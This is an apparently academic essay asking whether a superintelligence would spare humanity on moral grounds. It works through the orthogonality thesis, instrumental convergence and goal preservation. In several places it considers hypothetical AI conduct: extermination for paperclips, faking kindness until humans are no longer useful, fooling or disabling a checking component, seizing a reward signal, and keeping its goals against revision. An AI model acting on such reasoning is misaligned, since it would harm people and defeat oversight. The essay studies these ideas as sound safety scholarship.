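# Would a superintelligence spare humanity on moral grounds? Intelligence, rationality and the wrongness of killing

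## The question and the two arguments for a merciful superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued about what such a mind would do with humanity. Many people think it would not exterminate us, because doing so would be wrong and a being so much more intelligent than we are would surely know that. If they are right, much of the worry about superintelligent AI is misplaced, because a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to work out how to make it so.

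The expectation has some merit. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, rejects it but first presents the case for it fairly. Other things being equal, a smarter person reasons and learns better, and that should include reasoning and learning about morality. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, while large parts of the German population did. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the physicists who left, Einstein among them, were Jewish and had reason to leave regardless of their moral insight. *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence and goodness, hedges less than Dung. It claims that "brighter minds tend toward increased compassion" and extends this from gifted children to language models.

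### How common the assumption is

In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine pre-registered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance, on a total of 3,895 participants recruited online in the United Kingdom. Participants read short descriptions of AI systems or, in some studies, of a man called Tom, and then rated what they expected the machine or the man to be like.

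In one study, 695 people read that experts had found either a person named Tom or an AI called OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in one trait, intelligence or morality. People who read about high intelligence expected more morality than those who read about low intelligence. This difference in described intelligence explained about 11 percent of the variation in morality ratings that other factors in the design left unexplained. In another study, 739 people gave ratings before and after a hypothetical scientific breakthrough that drastically raised one trait. A jump in intelligence raised the morality ratings, more for the AI than for Tom.

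"More moral" might only mean "better informed about morality", which would be reasonable to expect of an intelligent machine, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence covered understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgments. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the AI or the man was working towards. That definition doesn't imply kindness, but participants still expected a more intelligent AI or man to be kinder. Among 353 participants, the level of intelligence accounted for 50 percent of the variation in competence ratings, by the same measure as before, and 16 percent of the variation in motivation ratings.

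In the last study, some 365 people rated directly, on a scale from −50 to 50, how much a leap in intelligence would change each trait. On average, they expected the AI's moral competence to rise by 1.25 standard deviations and its moral motivation by 0.92. The figures for Tom were almost identical. But they expected the smarter AI to be more dangerous (0.46) as well as more trustworthy (0.78). Across the nine studies, higher intelligence sometimes raised the perceived danger, sometimes lowered it and sometimes did not change it.

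The motivation result calls for some caution because the comparison starts from a very unintelligent machine, which participants might assume has no motives. Part of the rise could then reflect a belief that smarter machines have motives at all, more than a belief that their motives are good. The participants were also mostly British and were judging imaginary cases. Still, people inferred morality from intelligence under several different study designs, so the inference seems common, although opinion surveys can't establish whether it is correct.

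### What the words mean

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the debate confuses two senses of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to whatever goals an agent has. General intelligence is the full range of human-like cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on goals and ask whether they are worth having. Superintelligence, as defined above, is general intelligence far beyond ours. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence must therefore be capable of ethical reasoning at a level far above ours, since ethical reasoning is clearly a domain of interest.

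A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Money is usually an instrumental goal, since people want it for what it buys. Moral regard for another being means treating its interests as mattering in themselves. A machine that kept humans alive only because it needed their labour would have no moral regard for them, and would lose its reason to keep them alive once it had better workers.

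### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example in this literature comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers mean well but make a big mistake in designing its goals, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

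Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, writes that the machine in this scenario acts without "any actual malice". Humans are made of material and live on land that it could use, and its goal does not include their survival. The danger is not limited to silly goals. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, and concludes that we could not expect humans to survive in the long run under it either.

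Anyone who expects mercy therefore has to explain why a mind that starts with no concern for humans would acquire some. Showing that a superintelligence would be free of cruelty, spite or the lust for domination would not help, because the paperclip maximiser is already free of them. Even Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, grants that a callously indifferent superintelligence is not obviously incoherent. Superior moral thinking may not be enough either. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to outdo humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but in the same paper he insisted that its designers would have to give it friendly motives. On his view, the paperclip maximiser could be better at moral philosophy than any human and still aim only to make paperclips.

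### Hume, Kant and the "morality explosion"

Chalmers traces the disagreement about intelligence and values to two eighteenth-century philosophers. David Hume thought value was independent of rationality, so a system could have arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and specifically that a fully rational being is fully moral. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) observes that popular debate about superintelligence mostly follows Hume.

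Chalmers works out what would happen if Kant were right. His paper is about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same. If intelligence goes with rationality, and rationality brings morality, then an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be "supermoral" as well as superintelligent, and presumably benign. But a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values of its predecessors as irrational, so humans would find it harder to settle in advance what later machines care about.

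Chalmers does not endorse this picture and has several reservations about it. Intelligence and rationality might not always go together. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be highly intelligent without it. Intelligence might also shape an agent's values without making them more moral. Finally, one can reject Kant's theses. Chalmers is more sympathetic to Hume, though he says he cannot be certain.

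In a footnote, he cautions Hume's side that discussions of AI tend to assume a design that keeps goals separate from reasoning. Such designs are certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but it is not obvious that all AIs will have them, or that humans do. This is a good reason not to treat Hume's view as a plain fact about machines.

### The two arguments

People who expect a superintelligence to spare us can reach that conclusion by two routes. The argument from rationality is short:

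1. Exterminating humanity is irrational.
2. A superintelligence is rational.

Therefore a superintelligence would not exterminate humanity.

The argument works only if "rational" means the same thing in both premises. If it means being good at finding means to one's ends, a superintelligence is rational more or less by definition, but it is hard to see why extermination would be irrational for an agent whose only end is paperclips. If being rational also requires having sensible ends, it is easier to believe that wiping out humanity to make paperclips is irrational, but much harder to be sure that every superintelligence would be rational. Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" rather than "rationality" in *The Superintelligent Will* because some philosophers build standards into rationality that a very capable machine might fail to meet.

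So a defender needs a single sense of the word that makes both premises true. They might argue that certain desires are contrary to reason in themselves, that a killer must contradict himself, or that killing us would damage the killer's own interests. The appeal to self-interest differs from the other two because, if it worked, it would keep us alive without any moral regard for us, and only for as long as killing us would damage those interests.

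The argument from moral truth is longer:

1. Moral truths exist.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Knowing them would motivate it.
4. That motive would outweigh its other goals.
5. Moral truths forbid exterminating humanity.

Therefore a superintelligence would not exterminate humanity.

Häggström sets out much the same chain. His "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines the claims that moral truths exist, that we can know them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He then asks separately what the true morality would imply about human extinction. For the third claim, it is better to distinguish having a motive from having one that outweighs the others. A man can know that he ought to repay a debt, feel motivated to do so, and still spend the money on something else.

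This chain of reasoning could fail for the paperclip maximiser at any step. There may be no moral truths, or reasoning may be unable to reach them. The machine may also find them and not care. Häggström imagines a superintelligent Go player that works out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments but is unmoved, because it cares about winning at Go. Or the paperclip maximiser may feel some reluctance but want the paperclips more. The most uncomfortable possibility is that it becomes perfectly moral and concludes that humanity should make way for something else. Oxford University Press warns of a version in which superintelligences converge on correct values and discover that we do not matter.

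Because the argument needs all five premises, modest doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and it is generous for some of these premises. The remaining 67 percent is not necessarily the chance of extermination, because a superintelligence might spare us for other reasons. For example, its makers might have managed to give it a final goal that includes our welfare.

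### Entailment, tendency and irrelevance

"Intelligence goes with morality" can express claims of very different strength, and defending one of them with evidence for another causes much confusion.

The strongest claim is that intelligence entails morality, meaning that any sufficiently intelligent agent must be moral. Observation cannot establish this, because however many kind geniuses we meet, the next one might be immoral. It would take an argument from the nature of reason or of morality that applies to every possible agent, and both arguments above need something that strong if they are to cover every superintelligence. A single possible agent that is highly intelligent and immoral would refute the claim, even if no such agent exists. Clever but immoral humans refute only the versions that place the threshold for sufficient intelligence within the human range, since a defender of the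 claim can always reply that no human has yet been intelligent enough.

A weaker claim is that intelligence makes morality more likely. Petersen defends something like this, arguing that ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. In his view, a machine must learn any complex final goal, learning a goal amounts to reasoning about it, and ethics can enter into that reasoning. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead to better conduct: instrumental reasons to behave well, lasting benevolent dispositions, and coming to value human welfare for its own sake. They doubt that any of these would make a highly intelligent AI behave better without deliberate design.

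Observation does count here, because whether smarter people or more capable AI systems behave better is evidence for or against the tendency. But a correlation supports it only if intelligence causes the better behaviour. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. A fair test would compare systems that differ in capability but have had the same moral training, or none. A tendency that holds among humans, who share a long history of living in groups, may also not hold among machines. Even if it does, it will have exceptions, and Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled. If that one were an exception, it would be little comfort that most others would have turned out kinder.

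The opposite extreme is the claim that intelligence has no bearing on morality, so that an agent's intelligence is no guide to how moral it is. Readers often confuse this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, and as Myers and Everett point out, it is fully compatible with a positive correlation in practice. Similarly, a person of any height can have any bank balance, even if tall people are richer on average.

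To support the claim that intelligence is irrelevant to morality, one would have to compare many kinds of agents, allow for differences in training and upbringing, and find no correlation between intelligence and moral behavior. A reliable correlation would refute the claim, even if smarter agents behaved worse. The claim is already false for moral competence, since it takes some intelligence to understand a norm or to foresee that an action will hurt someone. It is plausible only for moral motivation.

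## Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, whatever those goals are. Many AI researchers use the word this way, and Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gave the idea its best-known mathematical form. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports that Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers before defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

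### A measure with no moral content

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, because that comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

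To get a general score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's performance over every environment and give simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for its next action.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It is never more than 1.
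- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.
- Υ(π) is the resulting score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

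The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as people do in intelligence tests. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Because the score is summed over all environments, it also favours agents that do well in many of them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excelled in one environment, but its score would be very low because it could do nothing else.

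The reward comes from the environment, and Legg and Hutter don't specify what it is given for. One environment may reward solving puzzles and another making paperclips. The formula does not exclude an environment that rewards killing, and would give it the same weight as any other environment of the same complexity. An agent that passed up rewards to avoid hurting someone would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical agent with no scruples. The agent without scruples would lose nothing in environments that reward kindness, because it would be kind there to get the reward.

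AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can build it, and the scores can't be calculated exactly because no program can compute K for every environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop.

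*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds two more criticisms. The score depends on which basic computer one uses to measure program length. And although almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. These are good reasons not to rank real machines with the formula, but they don't support the hope that intelligence brings morality, because fixing them would change how much each environment counts without making the rewards more moral.

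### Bostrom's exceptions and Hume

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. He includes "more or less" in his thesis to allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. For a system to have a goal at all, the goal may need to be connected to how the system makes decisions, which takes processing power. An intelligent machine that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

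None of these exceptions makes humanity safer. They rule out unintelligent agents with complex goals and intelligent agents that want to be unintelligent, and the paperclip maximiser is neither. Bostrom also notes that his thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal, including respecting humans, would be easy in practice.

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would form certain moral beliefs, and that those beliefs would move it to act. This objection fails if Hume's theory of motivation is right, because on that theory beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it, and he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent's moral beliefs might motivate it, but a standing desire might be strong enough to override them. A mind might be extremely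 intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be possible to build a system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but still pursues its goal very effectively.

Bostrom's critics understand a superintelligence as a mind that would outdo us at everything, including ethics, so it is hard to accept that such a machine might never form the relevant beliefs. It is much easier to imagine it having an overriding desire. People often act against moral beliefs that move them somewhat, and a superintelligence could have a stronger competing desire than any human has. The alien system is harder to assess, because Bostrom only says that the thesis would hold if someone could build one.

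### Making paperclips for pay

The thesis has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, for any goal that intelligence could help achieve, at least one possible agent pursues that goal intelligently. The strong version adds that such an agent need not be any more complicated, inefficient or twisted than an agent with a nicer goal. The only difficulty comes from the goal itself. If only the weak version were true, an intelligent paperclip maximiser might be so contrived that nobody would ever come close to building one.

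The main argument for the strong version starts by supposing that rich aliens credibly promised humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would soon be working out where to find more metal, how to build better factories and how to keep wars from interrupting production. They would still take time to eat, and they would fund basic science if they expected it to raise output later. How best to make paperclips is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on why someone wants them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore reason in the same way and act on the same answers.

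A mind without curiosity would not necessarily be bad at science. If following one's curiosity leads to more paperclips in the end, an agent at least as good as we are at predicting consequences can see this and explore for the sake of paperclips. This argument seems right about an agent that is already intelligent, but it is less convincing about how an agent becomes intelligent. The people in the example grew up with many interests besides money, and those interests may have helped make them capable. The argument therefore doesn't show that a mind could become that intelligent while wanting only to make paperclips.

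### Armstrong's defence in three steps

Stuart Armstrong gives a longer defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are too unwieldy to use. An agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function as an intelligent being. Setting these goals aside, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He accepts that his arguments do not prove this for the agents humans could build, though they make it more likely. For those agents he tries to prove only a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals.

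**Such agents can exist.** AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives, and Armstrong points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward. (AIXI strictly pursues the reward signal and not the paperclips, so it might prefer to seize control of the signal if it could.) Since AIXI cannot exist in our world, he imagines an equally powerful designer trying to build a machine that could exist here and would achieve some goal G. If the designer succeeds, an intelligent machine with goal G is physically possible.

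The thought experiment can't prove the thesis, because whether the designer would succeed is the question at issue. Its main use is to show how much a critic has to deny. If no efficient machine with goal G can exist, then no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one, and a human society with a strong motive, vast resources and a million years could never build one. Armstrong adds that a society can itself count as an agent, so the critic must also hold that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. The example of the aliens and their million dollars illustrates the same point.

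**If humans can build human-level AI, they can give it a very wide range of goals.** This is trivial if the machine has a separate utility function, a formula that scores outcomes according to the machine's goals, because its builders can replace the formula. Many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function. For these, Armstrong appeals to the variety of human goals, which have included those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks we could build an AI with any goal that some human has had, if necessary by copying the person's brain.

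Armstrong extends his argument beyond human goals by pointing out that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. A machine could contain a simple component that checks progress towards a goal G and punishes or erases the rest of the machine if progress stops. If the rest of the machine values its own survival above all, the whole will work towards G. The obvious weakness is that the threatened part has a reason to fool or disable the component that checks it. Armstrong expects that a humanlike mind in this position would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but he gives little reason to think that other kinds of mind would.

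**The same holds for superintelligences.** Armstrong distinguishes two ways to deny this. "Incompleteness" is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals in certain large categories. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Mercy would require either convergence on goals compatible with our survival or a kind of incompleteness that excludes all the lethal goals.

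Armstrong argues against convergence on the grounds that builders who want to achieve a goal G will try to stop their machine from drifting away from it, and so will a self-improving machine that has that goal. Convergence requires nearly all these builders and machines to fail, even when they know about the danger. He also asks why machines that miss their intended goals should all end up with goals in the same small range.

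This is a good question to put to someone who believes in convergence but cannot explain it. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, can answer that minds that reason well might reach the same moral conclusions for the same reason that mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. Armstrong stays out of the debate about moral realism, so his case against convergence is incomplete. In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he said the paper would succeed if it forced believers in a naturally moral AI to argue for their view, and it does well by that standard.

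His best argument about superintelligence involves an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each action would lead to and chooses the one that best advances G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

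A believer in convergence might answer that a real superintelligence would have its own moral views and would refuse to advise a killer. But they would then need to explain why nobody could build a system that predicts the world equally well without holding those views or caring about people.

### Three routes from intelligence to kindness

Intelligence might still lead to kindness in most cases, even if it doesn't have to. Fox and Shulman considered three ways this could happen and found all of them unreliable. LessWrong's wiki article *Benevolence*, which Fox helped write and which draws on their paper, explains much of the reasoning.

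Self-interest is the simplest reason a superintelligence might spare humanity. People cooperate because they expect favours in return, want a good reputation or fear punishment. This works when the parties have roughly equal power, but a much more intelligent AI need not care about any reward or punishment that humans could deliver. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) reports that Fox illustrated this problem in a talk with the way humans treat horses. A horse can do little to reward or punish its owner.

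An agent might also acquire a lasting disposition to be kind. If others can tell real altruists from calculating ones, they will trust the real ones more, so sincere kindness can help the agent reach its goals. However, this works only if others also have something to offer the agent. A superintelligence that needed human trust for a while might do just as well by faking kindness, and once it no longer needed us, it would have no reason to seek our trust.

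Finally, an agent that starts out being kind because it benefits might come to value kindness for its own sake. *Benevolence* attributes this idea to Kant but doubts that a sufficiently powerful AI would change in this way. A paperclip maximiser would make fewer paperclips if it came to care about humans, so it has a reason to avoid the change.

Cannon agrees with Fox that nobody should count on kindness emerging by itself, but he questions some of the arguments. He answers the example of the horses with the growing influence of the animal rights movement. That movement shows that powerful beings can come to care about weak ones. But its members are not responding to rewards or punishments from animals, so it is not evidence that self-interest protects the weak. It supports the hope of a moral shift, but only in humans, who are already capable of sympathy.

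Cannon also asks whether a machine whose goal is to win at chess or cure cancer could succeed if it destroyed the conditions that make that goal possible. A chess machine needs an opponent, but the opponent could be another machine. If the goal is only that nobody has cancer, killing every patient would achieve it.

### Possible goals and likely goals

In the same talk, Fox observed that humanity could survive in only a very small fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. He inferred that most complex goals are probably incompatible with our welfare. Even if that is true of possible goals, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will probably have a lethal one, because developers do not choose goals at random. Nearly all of them want a machine that leaves humans alive. Armstrong acknowledges that particular teams will build the first AIs and aim at a narrow target.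 He presents the thesis to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

How likely an AI is to have a dangerous goal depends on how easily developers can give it that goal, which the orthogonality thesis does not cover. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with humanlike values. If so, intelligence and goals might be related in practice, but in a way that is bad for us.

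According to Dung, refuting the thesis itself would require showing that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, a machine that became superintelligent would normally pick up moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. This reply is good if Railton means only moral understanding, but weaker if being "responsive" to moral considerations includes being moved by them, because Railton would then be describing the kind of dependence that Dung asks for.

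Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Developers choose the rewards, and the system can learn to maximise almost any reward that does not come too rarely. Some systems playing video games found they could collect points by moving in circles forever, and did so with great skill. Dung admits that it remains open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could also develop under almost any reward.

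### The objection that intelligence is never neutral

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals because both served survival. Values act as filters that show an animal what is relevant. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest of the scene.

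Heylighen thinks that any real intelligence needs such filters because of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that judged everything by its effect on the number of paperclips would have far too much to consider. Language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. Heylighen thinks they absorb human values in the process, so a language model planning a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

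Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but it doesn't have to be kind to do that. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining anything like 4 × 10^88 sequences, because they can estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win. The goal of winning is enough to guide them. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts work only in narrow domains, and a paperclip maximiser would need good estimates about the whole world. But it could learn many of them from human writing without sharing the writers' aims.

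Heylighen argues that no agent could ever list and remove every possible obstacle to paperclip production, from termites to meteorites. But an agent would not need a complete list to remove humanity, which would be a conspicuous obstacle.

Evolved values are also not especially moral. Heylighen writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he finds it reassuring that AI systems did not evolve by competing for resources. So by his own account, the minds that evolved together with their values are the ones driven to dominate others.

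His description of language models also fits the orthogonality thesis better than he allows. He says they have no goals of their own and work towards goals that users give them. He also accepts that developers must train them to refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb. This training would be unnecessary if knowledge always came with good values.

The objection is stronger against the strong version of the thesis. Heylighen predicts that a language model forced to maximise a single quantity would become less creative, less adaptive and therefore less intelligent. If he is right, pursuing a single-minded goal reduces an agent's intelligence, and the strong version is false. This would refute the weak version only if the reduction were so large that no single-minded agent could be very intelligent, which he has not shown.

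### What a definition leaves open

If intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, the definition allows for an intelligent paperclip maximiser. This proves little, because an opponent can reserve "intelligent" for minds with sensible goals, which excludes the paperclip maximiser. The machine could still take the Earth apart under either definition, since the choice between them does not change what a machine can do or which machines people can build.

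Armstrong's oracle and the example of the paid paperclip makers are more valuable because they do not depend on a definition. They give reasons to think that the abilities involved in planning and prediction can serve almost any goal. But a superintelligence would also have other abilities, including, as Müller and Cannon stress, the ability to ask whether its goals are worth having. This question can't arise in Legg and Hutter's framework, because every agent has the fixed goal of maximising its reward. We can't infer from a definition of intelligence how a superintelligence would answer it.

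## Reflection on goals and the power to change them

Müller and Cannon argue that the ability to question one's goals undermines the usual case for fearing superintelligence. The first premise of that case, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they think the first is true only of general intelligence and the second only of instrumental intelligence, which would mean that no single machine fits both.

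### The dilemma

AlphaZero plays Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to look beyond the game and realise, for example, that it needs electricity or could win by killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon describe this ability to see a problem in a wider context as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

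But someone who can step outside a game can also ask whether winning it matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon therefore imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. People who fear superintelligence suppose that it could have thoughts like these:

- I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank.
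- I can't win if someone turns me off.
- I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances.

Yet the same people seem to suppose that it could not have thoughts like these:

- It is more honourable to win by playing well than by bribery.
- Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate rights.
- It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

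Müller and Cannon find the line between the two lists arbitrary. They argue that a machine that can think of everything on the first list should be able to think of everything on the second, and might then change its goal. A machine that can do neither is too narrow to be the threat people describe. Müller and Cannon accept that such a machine could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

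Their examples don't quite support them. The general gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, and nothing in the story leads her to doubt that the war is worth winning. The adult who lets the child win presumably cared about the child before the game started. Both drop a lesser goal for one they already have. A machine could keep widening its view of a problem in this way indefinitely to look for better means, without ever finding a reason to stop wanting to win.

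### Häggström's four cases

Müller and Cannon list four possible reasons a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals. It might be able to reflect on them but not do so. It might reflect but never revise them, or it might revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

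Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He also rules out a machine revising its goal but carrying on exactly as before, because in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design. A superintelligence would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, because finding good ones is a large part of being intelligent. People sometimes consider what their lives are for, and they seem to do this more than other animals. Häggström calls it a wild extrapolation to infer from this that a superintelligence would do it even more.

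He defends the remaining possibility, that an agent could reflect on its goals without revising them. Dung takes the same position when he separates the ability to reconsider a goal from the motive to change it. A superintelligence would probably have the ability, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would usually have no motive to change that goal.

Häggström answers the complaint about the two lists by distinguishing between considering a proposition and accepting it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can. But intelligence also helps a mind avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. He then argues that a machine that cares only about Go would reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. To that machine, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, and killing everyone would not reduce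 its wins.

This part of the reply overlooks that a superintelligence would know what humans mean by calling something bad and could ask whether killing is bad in that sense. Häggström's point about the Ten Commandments is a better answer. The machine could see that killing us breaks a human standard and still not care. On this version, the distinction between the lists is not arbitrary, because thoughts about bribery and electricity help the machine win, so it has a reason to look for them and act on them. It can have the moral thoughts too, but they don't help it achieve its goals.

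### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, a tendency Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". Häggström derives this tendency from a simple example in which something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.

1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
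2. It has not changed its goal yet, so the only standard it has is the number of paperclips.
3. It therefore asks whether keeping its goal or switching would lead to more paperclips.
4. If it switched, its future self would protect forests and not replace them with paperclip factories.
5. Keeping the goal leads to more paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

More intelligence would not help it escape this reasoning. A smarter machine would only see more clearly how many paperclips it would lose.

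The argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put it in mathematical form and looked for situations in which it fails. They concluded that an agent's power to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the modification and judges them by its current utility function. Two rules show why the second condition matters:

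- Maximise E[Σ u₀(sₜ)]
- Maximise E[Σ uₜ(sₜ)]

sₜ is the state of the world at time t, u₀ is the agent's current utility function, and uₜ is the one it will have at time t. E is the expected value, and Σ adds up the scores over time. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips a day for ten days, each worth one point, or rewrite its goal so that it gets 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. Under the first rule, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and rewriting it scores 0, because the agent counts only paperclips. Under the second rule, keeping the goal still scores 1,000, but rewriting it scores 10,000. An agent following the second rule would therefore change its goal, but it would choose whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, which need not be a moral one.

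In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test whether agents with very different desires would make similar choices. He finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are random. This bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its desires, but it makes moral self-reform unlikely in an agent that starts with no moral desires.

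Some philosophers deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it cannot later be failing to pursue a goal it has. A critic in an online discussion of the paper adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. According to the paper, she is not irrational on either day if she doesn't press it. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is choosing something that will prevent it.

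The critic seems to be right about any goal that concerns the future. Someone who wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday has a reason on Monday to make sure it gets painted. But even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that changing a goal is permissible. They do not claim that AI systems will change their goals, and an agent that is free to drop its interest in paperclips still needs something to make it care about people.

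### When changing goals pays

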